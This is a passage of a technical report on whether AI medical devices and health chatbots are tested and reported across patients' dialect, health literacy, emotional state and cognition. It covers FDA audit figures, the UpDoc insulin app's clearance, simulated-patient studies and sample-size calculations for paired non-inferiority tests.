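| Coalition for Health AI guidance | Nobody | Recommends it without binding force | Bias assessment by hospitals |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Researchers, if a journal requires it | Recommends it without binding force | Names languages, for reporting only |
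| Health Canada guidance | Nobody directly | Recommends it without binding force | Identity factors, including disability |
| MHRA's AI Airlock and the national commission | Nobody | No grade | They test methods and give advice |
| NHS England's scribe guidance, through DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Makers and health organisations in England | Covers it only by a general duty | Hazards that the product could cause |
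| Section 1557 regulation | Hospitals, insurers and others with federal funding | Covers dialect and cognitive state only by a general duty; silent on literacy and emotion in software | National origin, race and disability |
| Health IT disclosure rule, until December 28, 2026 | Developers of certified record software | Names cognitive state in binding text, through a data standard; covers the rest only by a general duty | Disclosure, with no test required |

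## What do makers of authorised devices actually test and report?

Makers of AI devices rarely publish results by age, sex or race, and none of the recent audits describes results by dialect, health literacy, emotional state or cognition. Most authorised devices analyse images and never receive a patient's words, so it is reasonable that they lack results for the last four. But the FDA's public documents on UpDoc, a diabetes app that patients can talk to, contain no such results either.

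### What FDA summaries say about patients

The FDA publishes a summary for most devices it authorises. The usual baseline for what these summaries contain is a 2024 review of 692 devices by Muralidharan and colleagues. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in this review, only 3.6% of the summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the patients in the test, 81.6% did not give their ages, and 99.1% had no socioeconomic information.

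Those figures describe who took part, not how well the devices worked for them. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found separate results for different patient groups for 60 of 691 devices. Of these, 49 had results by sex, 37 by age and 17 by race or ethnicity. Among the other groupings recorded, five devices had results by body mass index, one by diabetes and one by skin tone, but none by language or cognition.

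Two other audits cover later devices. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed 903 devices and found a clinical performance study for 505 of them. Of those studies, 145 had information on sex subgroups and 117 had information on age subgroups. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined the 168 devices authorised in 2024. The participants' sex appeared in 73 summaries and their race or ethnicity in 26.

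The audits counted different things, so the shares in the table don't form a trend.

| Audit | Devices or summaries | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muralidharan and colleagues | 692, from 1995 to 2023 | Race or ethnicity of test patients | 3.6% |
| Lin and colleagues | 691, from 1995 to July 2023 | Results for any subgroup | 8.7% |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903, up to August 2024 | Information on sex subgroups | 16.1% |
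| Almarie and colleagues | 168, from 2024 | Race or ethnicity of participants | 15.5% |
| Salih and colleagues | 1,105, from 2021 to 2025 | Subgroup results or other evidence on fairness | 11.8% |

Salih and colleagues give a higher figure, 25%, because they first excluded 586 summaries in which they found no relevant evidence. They screened for words such as "bias" and "fairness" but not "subgroup", "sex" or "race", so they could have missed a summary that simply tabulated results for men and women. However, they also checked by hand the summaries that contained none of their keywords.

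Two of the audits found that reporting on subgroups or fairness has become more common. Lin and colleagues found subgroup results for 2.5% of devices cleared before 2021 and 19.3% of those cleared later. Among the summaries that Salih and colleagues included, the share with evidence on fairness rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025, but the share with evidence on usability fell from 36.2% to 16.2%. That fall is a concern because usability tests are where a maker would be most likely to notice a patient with low literacy or poor memory struggling.

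### What is known about devices sold in Europe

Much less information is public in the EU. Windecker and colleagues note that the EU has no dedicated public list of CE-marked AI devices. The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implantable and class III devices, so the maker of a class IIa symptom checker doesn't have to publish one.

Researchers who study European products therefore have to rely on journal articles. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) covers 545 validation studies of 252 radiology products, found through a register of CE-marked AI and a search of the medical literature. Many of these products are also sold in the United States. Results by age, sex or race appeared in 83 studies (15%), with 67 reporting by age, 62 by sex and 9 by race or ethnicity.

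Newer studies were not detectably more likely to report subgroup results, and neither were manufacturer-funded studies. So although FDA summaries have improved, journal articles have not clearly done the same. Journal articles also don't make up for what the summaries leave out, since only 52 of the 252 products had a study that gave both subgroup results and the number of patients in each group.

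Walston and colleagues also show how much an overall figure can hide. If a study gives a device's overall sensitivity and a group's share of the patients, the lowest sensitivity the group could have is:

minimum sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) ÷ group's share

The triage tool in the earlier example caught 95% of heart attacks, and 10% of the patients having them spoke dialect. Its sensitivity for dialect speakers could have been anywhere from 50%, if every missed heart attack was theirs (1 − 0.05 ÷ 0.10), to 100%, if none was. Readers can't narrow that range when a maker reports who took part but gives only an overall result.

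### Why most devices never receive a patient's words

The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 authorisations by autumn 2026, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. Most are for reading scans. A slightly earlier count in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* puts 1,059 of 1,357 devices (78%) in radiology and 126 in cardiology, where devices often analyse heart tracings or ultrasound. The other 172 are in neurology and smaller specialties, and probably include most products that take in speech or text.

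A chest X-ray looks the same whether the patient says "diabetes" or "sugar", so makers of X-ray-reading software have no reason to report results by dialect. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review, similarly lists different relevant factors for different uses: accent, dialect and speech impairment for dictation software; reading level for communication with patients; and factors such as age, equipment and the operator's experience for images from inside the womb.

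Communication can still affect an image indirectly. A confused patient may move in a scanner or breathe when told not to, and the blurred image could be harder for software to read. But the maker can test for that with blurred images.

Few of the devices in these audits could have been affected by a patient's communication style, so the audits can't show that makers neglect it. They found that makers often don't report even age and sex, which are in almost every patient's record. Makers of language-based devices would have to do considerably better to report on traits that records rarely contain.

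### UpDoc, a diabetes app that patients talk to

UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A clinician sets the treatment plan, and the patient reports blood sugar readings, meals, insulin doses and symptoms by keypad, chat or voice. The software calculates the next dose from the plan. The FDA cleared UpDoc on December 23, 2025 (510(k) number K253281).

UpDoc's predicate, d-Nav, also calculates insulin doses, but patients type in their data or transfer it from a glucose meter. In a summary included in the clearance documents (FDA, 2025), UpDoc's maker names voice and chat as a key difference. The company concludes that UpDoc raises no new issues of safety or effectiveness, and the FDA agreed that the two products were substantially equivalent.

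That decision affects later products because a De Novo review would have let the FDA attach special controls on testing. Instead, UpDoc falls under the same regulation as lung-function calculators. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, notes in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) that this regulation has no detailed list of special controls. The maker of another talking insulin app could now use UpDoc as its predicate.

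The table sets out what the FDA's documents contain on communication style.

| Question | What the documents contain |
|---|---|
| Languages at clearance | None named |
| Languages planned | Spanish and Mandarin, as examples |
| Reading level | None given |
| Patients it is not for | People with type 1 diabetes |
| Clinical study | None |
| People in the usability test | Adults with type 2 diabetes and clinicians |
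| Accuracy of voice or chat entry | No figures |
| Results by language, literacy, distress or cognition | None |

The evidence about patients comes from usability testing. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, participants varied in their experience with technology and their proficiency at managing diabetes. Proficiency is the closer of the two to health literacy, but they differ, since a doctor newly diagnosed with diabetes might know the medical terms but have little practice managing the disease. The FDA doesn't report how many patients took part or how they spoke.

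UpDoc's handling of symptoms shows why testing across dialects could matter. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan covers, the app may change the dose, or lock and tell the patient to seek medical attention. If the plan doesn't cover the symptom, the app always locks. This prevents it from raising the insulin dose of someone who has just become unwell, but only if it recognises that the patient has reported a symptom. Some people in the American South say "swimmy-headed" when they feel dizzy, which can be a sign of low blood sugar. If the app recorded no symptom, it could raise the dose when it should have locked.

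The app could also mishear numbers. If a patient says "one-fifteen" and the app hears "one-fifty", a normal reading becomes a high one, given a target range of 80 to 130. UpDoc's design limits the harm from such mistakes. Patients can always use the keypad, a clinician has set the plan, and by default a single adjustment can't exceed 20%. The app can also average several readings, which reduces the effect of an occasional error but would help much less if the app misheard a patient's accent in the same way every morning.

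### Has the FDA authorised a generative AI device?

Sources disagree about whether the FDA has authorised any device that uses generative AI. On June 10, 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the FDA did not appear to have done so. On June 25, UpDoc announced that it had clearance for what it calls the first medical software with patient-facing large language models, as McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports.

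Innolitics was at first unsure whether the announcement referred to K253281 or to a newer clearance that the FDA had yet to publish. By August it had settled on K253281, which its *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites as showing that a narrow, clinician-supervised language model function can obtain 510(k) clearance. But a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services later told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices, none of them generative.

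The timing could explain what the Congressional Research Service wrote, but not the department's later statement. More likely, the government and the company are describing different parts of the product. According to the law firm Steptoe's analysis, *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a fixed algorithm calculates the dose and the language model handles the conversation. The FDA's documents describe a "Conversation Service" but never mention a language model, so the FDA may classify UpDoc by its dose calculator, which isn't generative.

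On this evidence, the FDA has cleared a device that, according to its maker, uses language models to talk to patients, but the agency doesn't count it as a generative AI device. The clearance therefore isn't evidence that the FDA examined how well a language model understands patients. Innolitics argues that because the model in such a design doesn't choose the dose, the main danger is that it will extract the wrong facts from the conversation. If so, the conversation is the part that most needs testing across communication styles, but the public documents contain the least about it.

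### Other products that use speech or descriptions

RecovryAI's patient-facing application, which received breakthrough designation in March 2026, is more clearly a generative AI product. But the FDA publishes a summary of a device's evidence only after authorising the device, so there is none for this one. The FDA has also given the designation to several generative tools that interpret X-rays or pathology images, for which patients' wording matters little.

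Limbic, a mental health software company, has an AI voice agent that provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone. The agent is in an FDA pilot called TEMPO, which lets companies collect data from real use without first getting authorisation. A caller's emotional register and accent could both affect a phone call about depression, so the pilot is a good opportunity to measure them. Taking part does not by itself produce a public summary like the one for UpDoc.

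Autism screening tools depend on language differently because the patient is a small child whose behaviour is often described by a parent. The review *Artificial-intelligence–based developmental screening for pre-school children (ages 3–6)* calls reporting by demographic group the weakest part of the evidence. It found stable accuracy across sex, race and ethnicity for one tool, SenseToKnow. For Canvas Dx and EarliPoint, both FDA-authorised, it found only partial information on race and nothing by sex. None of the three had results by language or socioeconomic status.

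| Product | What it takes in | FDA status | Public results by language |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDoc | Patient's speech, chat and keypad entries | Cleared in December 2025 | None in the FDA's documents |
| Canvas Dx | Questionnaire answers and home videos | Authorised | None in the review |
| EarliPoint | Child's eye movements | Authorised | None in the review |
| RecovryAI's application | Conversation with the patient | Breakthrough designation only | No FDA summary yet |
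| Limbic's voice agent | Phone conversation | In the TEMPO pilot | No FDA summary yet |

The gap matters more for Canvas Dx than for EarliPoint, because a parent who misunderstands a Canvas Dx question about their child's behaviour may give an answer that changes the result. EarliPoint uses eye tracking, which doesn't depend on the parent's vocabulary.

### How a study's exclusions reach the label

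Suppose a maker tests a triage chatbot only on people who speak fluent English and have no cognitive impairment. The maker could state both limits in the indications for use, so buyers would know whom the evidence covers. Or it could write "adults with new symptoms" and mention the limits only in the study report. The second label covers a much larger market, but a buyer who read only that label could not tell that the chatbot had never been tested on a person with dementia.

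UpDoc's documents explicitly exclude type 1 diabetes, as one would expect of a limit based on disease. The plan to add Spanish and Mandarin suggests that the cleared version worked only in English, but the indications cover every adult with type 2 diabetes and don't mention English.

The company took that population from d-Nav, and the FDA's comparison describes the two products' intended users as the same. Defining the population that broadly was fairly safe when users entered numbers on a keypad, because a strong accent or slurred speech doesn't affect typed numbers. The same wording now covers people who speak to the app, without warning that it may interpret some users' speech less accurately.

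UpDoc requires a prescription, which provides some protection because a clinician can decide that it doesn't suit a patient who speaks little English or forgets what she ate. But the clinician would have to decide without published figures on how the app performs for such patients.

The clearance includes a predetermined change control plan, which lets the company make listed changes without submitting a new 510(k) for FDA review, as long as it follows agreed checks. One category covers interface changes, including adding Spanish and Mandarin or new colours and icons. The checks include expert review and, depending on risk, more usability testing, but they don't specifically include measuring how often the app understands a Spanish speaker correctly. The plan mentions only instructions and the app's interface, so it is unclear whether the company could also use it to let patients speak to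 the app in Spanish.

### Not tested, or not reported?

Auditors working from public documents usually can't tell whether a maker skipped a test or ran it and left out the result. Windecker and colleagues separate the two where they can. For 218 of the 903 devices (24%), the maker stated that it had done no clinical performance study. For another 180 (20%), the documents didn't show whether it had done one. Of the 505 devices with a study, 360 had no information on sex subgroups. Their makers may not have done the analysis, or may have left the result out of the summary.

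The FDA may know more than the public does, because its reviewers see the full submission. Salih and colleagues also stress that the absence of evidence from a summary doesn't prove that the device falls short. But a hospital choosing a product can't use results it can't see.

UpDoc's 510(k) involved no clinical testing, according to the company. It is not known whether the company tested speech from people with different accents. The FDA's summary refers to software testing "across anticipated use scenarios", which may or may not have included a Southern accent or a patient with slurred speech.

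Innolitics traces UpDoc to a randomised trial at Stanford, published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2023, that tested a voice system for adjusting insulin. The trial ended in December 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, one of the models UpDoc was reportedly using in January 2024. Even if the trial had compared patients by accent or literacy, its results would describe an older system.

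## How would a sound test be designed, and how many cases would it need?

A maker could test a text-based product by giving it the same cases in plain standard English and in each style its patients use, then checking that accuracy falls by no more than a margin set in advance. Under reasonable assumptions, the maker would need about 420 cases to test one style and about 700 to test eight. Calculating these numbers is easier than obtaining wordings that resemble real patients' speech or deciding whether a reworded case should still get the same answer.

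The test has six steps:

1. Choose the styles from the product's intended use
2. Obtain every case in every style
3. Check whether rewording has changed the clinical meaning
4. Run each version several times
5. Score the answers
6. Compare the loss of accuracy with the margin

### Choosing the styles

Suppose a maker sells a triage tool for US adults with new symptoms. The table's baseline is calm, plain, standard English, and it adds two other levels of each trait.

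| Trait | Baseline | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | Standard American English | Southern English | African American English |
| Health literacy | Knows common medical words | Knows only everyday words | Can't name own illnesses or medicines |
| Emotional register | Calm | Frightened | Minimising |
| Cognitive state | Clear | Forgetful | Confused |

That gives eight styles to compare with the baseline. The list leaves out many patients, including those who speak English as a second language or have aphasia, so the maker would have to justify its choice. It could cite the number of patients in each group and the harm a mistake would do them. The maker should also settle the list before seeing any results, so that it can't drop the style on which its product did worst.

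### Where the wordings come from

The maker has four main sources of wordings.

| Source | Realism | Control over the clinical facts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real messages or recordings | Highest | Lowest, because each patient has a different illness | Permission, removing identities and labelling by clinicians |
| Machine rewordings | Uncertain | Highest | Very low, apart from checking |
| Simulated patients | Uncertain, though they can answer questions | Fairly high if software checks each reply | Low, apart from checking |
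| Standardized patients | Fairly high, though actors aren't ill | Fairly high with a good script | High |

Real messages are the best evidence of how patients write, but each patient sends only one version, so the maker has to compare groups of patients whose illnesses may differ. Machine rewordings solve that problem for single messages. When a chatbot asks follow-up questions, simulated or standardized patients can answer them.

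*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) is a large paired test with simulated patients, based on 1,387 diagnostic cases from exam questions and a medical journal. GPT-4o sorted the facts of each case into a record with 24 fields, such as symptom location and current medicines, and three resident physicians corrected the records. A simulated patient then answered a "doctor" model's questions from the record while playing a persona with a given education, emotion, fluency in English and occupation. Every persona worked from the same records, so none had harder cases. Across 15 models, diagnostic accuracy was about 7 to 8 points lower with the least educated persona than with the most educated.

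But the personas differed in more than wording. The instructions for the patient who cannot read ask for short sentences and give the example of someone who can't say when the pain began. The instructions for the patient with medical training ask for five to eight sentences and allow the patient to suggest diagnoses, although a general rule told every patient not to draw medical conclusions. The gap in accuracy therefore reflects both the patient's style and how much the patient reveals, so a maker could not tell from it whether to improve the model's comprehension or its questions.

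PatientSim, a simulator that Kyung and colleagues published in 2025, comes closer to covering the four traits. According to *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), it varies a patient's language proficiency, personality, recall and confusion. Researchers can combine these settings. *MoBayes* (2026), for example, used a "Dazed" patient with poor recall and moderate confusion, and an "Overanxious" one who reports too much. PatientSim has no separate setting for dialect. It is also easy to leave out patients who play down their symptoms. *DischargeBench* includes one, but in MedRoundsQA only the manual worker does this, so a tester couldn't separate the effect of minimising symptoms from that of occupation.

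PatientSim relies on instructions to keep the simulated patient faithful to the medical record. Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues (2026), in *VeriSim*, argue that instructions are not enough, because a model told to have a poor memory may invent a timeline that contradicts the record. Their simulator splits each reply into separate medical claims and checks them against the record, using a database of medical terms. If the patient takes a blood pressure drug and doesn't have diabetes, the simulator allows "I take my blood pressure pill" but blocks "I take my diabetes pill". The checks cut the rate of invented symptoms from 24.2% to 6.7%, while realism fell from 4.18 to 4.05 out of 5. The 24.2% comes from VeriSim with its checks turned off, so it doesn't show how often PatientSim's patients invent symptoms.

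Standardized patients cost much more. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) needed 32 psychiatrists to play the patients in 120 text consultations and another 15 to score the transcripts. Members of the public cost less. In the University of Oxford study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues paid 1,298 people £2.25 each, about £2,900 in all, to act on written medical scenarios.

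A maker would probably do best to combine these sources. Machine rewordings could supply the hundreds of cases that the statistics require, and simulated patients could test the follow-up questions. A smaller sample of real people would then show whether either realistically represents the patients who will use the product.

### Does a reworded case still deserve the same answer?

A change of dialect should rarely change the answer. "I got sugar" and "I have type 2 diabetes" state the same fact, so they call for the same advice. Distress or confusion may need to change the answer, because either can be a symptom. If an older man writes clearly that it burns when he urinates, an appointment the next day may be enough. If he has also become confused since that morning, the infection may have spread to his blood, and he needs emergency care. A tool that gave him the same advice in both cases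 would be consistent but dangerous. This problem is routine in psychiatry because, as Schmidgall and colleagues point out, mental illness can itself impair how a patient gives a history.

The tester should therefore compare each answer with the correct advice for that version of the message, not just with the answer to the original.

| Change to the message | What should happen to the advice |
|---|---|
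| "Sugar" replaces "diabetes" | It stays the same |
| The patient adds "it's probably nothing" | It usually stays the same |
| The patient can't name a medicine | It stays the same, or the tool asks about the medicine |
| The patient sounds terrified | It stays the same or becomes more urgent |
| The patient is newly confused | It often becomes more urgent |

At least two clinicians could set the correct advice for each reworded message by reading it without seeing the original. If their advice differs from the correct advice for the original, the maker can give the reworded version its own correct answer or drop it from the test. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues dropped such cases in the comparison with physicians described earlier. Dropping them is simpler but removes the messages in which style matters clinically, so a maker that does this should report how many it dropped from each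 style.

Software can do part of the checking. Shawon and colleagues numbered each fact in a patient's profile and had their simulator mark which fact each phrase expressed. For example, it marked "talked to someone" as expressing individual psychotherapy. The researchers removed these markers before the decision aid read the replies. The simulated patients expressed 96.6% of 8,210 medical concepts accurately. This method can catch a changed fact, but it can't establish that a vague phrase still gives a doctor enough to act on.

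Confused patients also leave facts out. The woman with chest pressure, for example, doesn't say that it has lasted forty minutes. If the tool gets her case wrong, the cause could be the missing duration or her rambling. A third version of her message, in plain English but also without the duration, would separate the two. Suppose the tool is right 95% of the time with complete plain messages, 89% with plain messages that lack one fact, and 84% with confused messages that lack the same fact. The missing fact then accounts for 6 of the 11 percentage points lost, and the confused wording accounts for the other 5. The maker could try to recover the 6 points by having the tool ask for the missing fact.

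### Do simulated patients behave like real ones?

The best evidence suggests that simulated patients don't behave enough like real people to replace them. Between August and October 2024, Bean and colleagues gave each participant one or two of ten scenarios. Participants had to choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would at home.

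When given the full scenarios directly, the models chose the right action 56.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. They named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, worse than the control group.

The researchers then replaced the people with simulated users, ten for each combination of scenario and model. The simulated users chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. They also varied far less than people do. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right action or none did. Their scores did little to predict which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated users scored 10 points higher on a scenario, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher for choosing the right action, and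 no higher for naming conditions.

Real people often left out information the chatbot needed. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of it, and in 7 of those the person mentioned more symptoms later. Small differences in wording also mattered. When two people described bleeding around the brain in very similar messages, the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

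The conversations also show that people can miss a relevant condition even after the chatbot mentions it. The chatbots mentioned one in 66% to 73% of conversations, about twice as often as people went on to name one. A rewording test would not catch this failure because it scores only the chatbot's replies.

The study is limited evidence about simulation because its models are old and its simulated users apparently had no instructions about communication style. Simulated users designed to forget details or play down symptoms might predict people's behaviour better. The participants also weren't ill, so real patients could behave differently from them.

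Schmidgall and colleagues, in a study led by Google DeepMind, used much newer models and got a less discouraging result. They trained a model to conduct psychiatric interviews and compared it with the untrained version on 60 scenarios. Psychiatrists played the patients in one comparison and a simulator played them in the other, and the same automated rater scored both. The trained model did better in both comparisons, overall and in every clinical category. But on a scale from 0 to 1, its average gain was 0.34 with the simulator and only 0.21 with psychiatrists. The simulator results also barely predicted which scenarios would improve most with psychiatrists (a correlation of 0.14, which could easily be chance). The model had trained with that simulator, which may explain some of the overestimate.

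On this evidence, a simulator can help a maker choose between two versions of a product, but it is much less suitable for proving that a dialect lowers accuracy by less than 5 points.

Simulated patients also tend to speak too fluently. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten language models with human actors answering the same clinicians' questions, across 1,095 exchanges about respiratory illness. The actors averaged 12.9 words per reply. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close, but several models used about three times as many words and one averaged 89.7. All ten used fewer hesitations and fillers than the actors, had a more varied vocabulary and kept more closely to the question. The researchers used actors because privacy rules make real consultations hard to obtain, so the gap between the models and real patients is unknown.

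*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found much the same in customer service. Simulated customers volunteered names, order numbers and dates, whereas a real customer might write, "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah". *Think Like a Doctor* found a similar weakness in PatientSim, whose simulated patients often gave enough detail for a diagnosis. When the researchers made these patients vaguer about where a symptom was and when it began, clinicians rated them as more realistic. *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (2026) traces part of the problem to earlier simulators' reliance on dialogue written by language models.

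Simulated patients who volunteer too much information make a test too easy. If a product fails with them, it will probably fail with real patients too, provided the simulated patients' wording isn't exaggerated. A pass is weaker evidence of how the product will perform with real patients.

### Confused patients and caricatures

Simulated confusion has very little evidence behind it. *Understanding Clinical Cognitive Dialogues Using Large Language Models* (Arumugam, Schumacher and colleagues, September 2026) described a collection of 33 real cognitive assessments of patients whose cognition ranged from normal to dementia. The researchers gave language models up to five turns of a conversation and the patient's cognitive status, then asked for the patient's next reply.

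The best model's replies shared few words with the real ones, scoring 0.18 out of 1 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. They could still be realistic, because a patient could have answered in many ways. Every model scored about 0.9 on a measure of similarity in meaning, but that doesn't prove the replies were realistic. Arumugam and colleagues say the exercise is not evidence that a model can accurately simulate cognitive impairment. They want clinical experts to evaluate generated replies before anyone uses them in teaching, and they call for tests for stereotyped portrayals.

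In the recordings, utterances averaged only five words across all speakers, and relatives or carers sometimes joined in. Simulators usually leave these features out. MedRoundsQA and VeriSim, for example, don't simulate a relative who could correct the patient about when the pain began. Researchers with ethics clearance can request the transcripts, which would help a maker check its simulated patients. But 33 people are too few to measure a product's accuracy for patients with dementia.

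Machine-written dialect can also become caricature. In MedRoundsQA, the example patient who cannot read says "I been having this pain" and "I ain't good with dates". Both are ordinary grammar in some American dialects, and plenty of people who talk that way read well. Giving this grammar to the illiterate patient repeats a stereotype and makes it impossible to tell whether a model reacted to dialect or to low literacy.

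Caricatured dialect can make a product look worse or better than it is. The product might fail on a sentence that contains more dialect features than any real speaker would use, or it might handle the sentence easily because a similar model wrote it. To avoid both problems, the maker could ask speakers of the dialect to describe a scenario in their own words, using pictures as prompts, as in a usability test. It could also check how often each feature appears in recordings of real speech.

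### Running and scoring the test

Some disagreement between two versions of a case comes from the model's usual variation between runs and could be mistaken for an effect of wording. Suppose a tool has a 95% chance of being right on each run, independent of its other runs. If a tester ran identical messages twice, one run would be right and the other wrong in 9.5% of cases (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). A tester can measure this variation by also running the original wording several times.

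Five runs of each version would be a reasonable start. The tester should average the results rather than take the majority answer, because a patient gets only one run. Extra runs don't replace extra cases.

When the tool has to choose from fixed options, such as an ambulance, an appointment or staying at home, a short program can score it by comparing its choice with the clinicians' answer. Free-text replies have to be read and judged, usually by another language model when there are thousands of them. *PatientHub* (2026) describes language-model judges as the practical way to measure realism and safety in patient simulation.

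Mohamed and colleagues tested their judge, GPT-4o, on 200 dialogues they had not used to refine its instructions. It agreed with the majority of three physicians about 88% to 90% of the time on whether a diagnosis was correct. That is good agreement, but an error rate of 10% to 12% is at least twice a 5-point margin. The errors largely cancel out if they are the same whatever the patient's style, but a judge that is harsher on answers given to one group can create a false gap or hide a real one.

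The tester should therefore measure the judge's agreement with clinicians separately for each style. Hiding the patient's words from the judge also helps. The judge in MedRoundsQA was given the original exam case, the proposed diagnosis and the correct one, so the persona's grammar could not influence it directly. Another good check, used by Shawon and colleagues, is to replace some medical concepts with different ones and see whether the human and automated raters detect the changes.

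A judge may also give higher scores to models related to it. GPT-4o was one of the 15 models in MedRoundsQA, so it judged its own diagnoses. *Regulatory Science Challenges for Generative AI Applications in Medical Devices*, a 2024 presentation by FDA scientists Garcia and Badano, lists "inter-model leakage" among the disadvantages of using models to evaluate models. Changing the judge can have a large effect. In a wider set of 127 scenarios, Schmidgall and colleagues found that training improved their Google model's score by 0.27 with a Google judge but by 0.165 with an OpenAI judge. Both judges scored the trained model higher, but if a gain of 0.2 had been required, the model would have passed only with the Google judge.

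### How many cases one style needs

A non-inferiority test requires the maker to show that the loss between the two wordings is smaller than the margin. The more obvious analysis, which looks for a statistically significant difference, is easier to pass with a small test, because almost any product would show no significant difference with only 20 cases.

Suppose the tool is 90% accurate in standard English and the margin is 5 points. The maker wants no more than a 2.5% chance of passing a tool that really loses 5 points, and a 90% chance of passing one that loses nothing. That second figure is the test's power. The number of cases also depends on how often the two versions disagree, meaning that the tool gets one right and the other wrong. If that happens in 10% of pairs, the calculation is:

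pairs needed = (1.96 + 1.28)² × disagreement ÷ margin² = 10.51 × 0.10 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 421

The 1.96 and 1.28 are the normal distribution values for the 2.5% error and the 90% power. If the maker used different cases for each style, it would need about 757 in each group (10.51 × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05²), or 1,514 in all. Pairing needs far fewer cases because a difficult case tends to be difficult in both wordings, so its difficulty cancels out when the two results are compared.

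| Pairs that disagree | Pairs needed for a 5-point margin | Pairs needed for a 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 211 | 1,314 |
| 10% | 421 | 2,627 |
| 18% | 757 | 4,729 |

The last row applies if the answers to the two versions are unrelated, in which case pairing does not reduce the number of cases needed per group. A small pilot would show which row applies. The margin matters even more, because halving it quadruples the number of cases. That gives makers a reason to prefer a wide margin, so they should have to justify it on clinical grounds. A 5-point margin allows up to one extra wrong answer for every 20 patients.

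In the 421-pair test, about 42 pairs would have one right answer and one wrong answer. If dialect changed 25 answers from right to wrong and 17 from wrong to right, the measured loss would be 1.9 points. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval would be 4.9 points, so the tool would just pass. With 27 losses and 15 gains, the measured loss would be 2.9 points, the upper end would be 5.9, and the tool would fail.

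These figures assume that the tool's true loss is zero. If its true loss is 2 points, which the margin allows, the test would need about 1,160 pairs to give the tool a 90% chance of passing. A maker that expects a small loss should plan a bigger test or fix the problem first.

Researchers often choose the size of a test partly by precedent. Mansouri and colleagues justify their 300 cases by comparison with earlier simulations that used 149 and 260. Three hundred cases were more than enough to detect the 15- to 25-point losses they found. Under the assumptions above, though, a tool with no true loss would have only a 78% chance of passing a test with 300 pairs.

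For voice products, the number of speakers matters as well as the number of recordings. Suppose 20 people with slurred speech each record 21 messages, for a total of 420. If the tool's results for the same speaker are slightly correlated (0.1), the recordings carry about as much information as 140 recordings from different people. To calculate this equivalent number, divide the total number of recordings by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of recordings per person and *r* is the correlation.

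### Eight styles, or 81 combinations

A tool that must pass in all eight styles could fail by chance in any of them. With 421 cases and no true loss in any style, it would pass all eight only 43% of the time (0.9⁸) if the results were independent. Raising that to 90% requires about 98.7% power in each comparison, which takes about 700 pairs. The true number is probably somewhat lower, because the eight comparisons share the same baseline answers and so tend to pass or fail together.

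The same 700 cases can be used to test every style. The tool would read each case in its original wording and eight rewordings, making 6,300 messages, or 31,500 answers with five runs each. Software could handle that fairly easily, but checking the 5,600 rewordings would take more effort, about 93 hours per clinician at one minute per rewording.

Real patients combine traits, but testing every combination would take a lot of work. Four traits at three levels each make 81 combinations. Even with only 421 cases, clinicians would have 33,680 rewordings to check, which would take each of them about 560 hours. Many of the combinations would also be hard to write convincingly. Mansouri and colleagues gave each simulated patient two communication barriers at once, because short replies with three began to look unrealistic.

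A better plan is to test the eight styles separately and add a few combinations that are common or especially dangerous. A frightened patient with low health literacy would be an obvious choice for an emergency service. Another would be an older dialect speaker with dementia, because the tool would have to interpret unfamiliar words with some facts missing.

### When a small average loss hides a dangerous one

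A tool can pass the overall test and still miss far more emergencies in one style than in others. Suppose a maker tests 1,000 cases, 100 of them emergencies.

| | Standard English | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies recognised, out of 100 | 96 | 80 |
| Other cases handled correctly, out of 900 | 804 | 812 |
| Overall accuracy | 90.0% | 89.2% |

Overall accuracy falls by only 0.8 points in dialect. If 10% of pairs disagree, the upper end of the confidence interval for that drop is about 2.8 points, so the tool passes a test that allows a 5-point drop. But it misses 20 emergencies in dialect and 4 in standard English. Overall accuracy changes little because only 100 of the 1,000 cases are emergencies, and slightly better results in dialect on the other 900 offset half of the loss.

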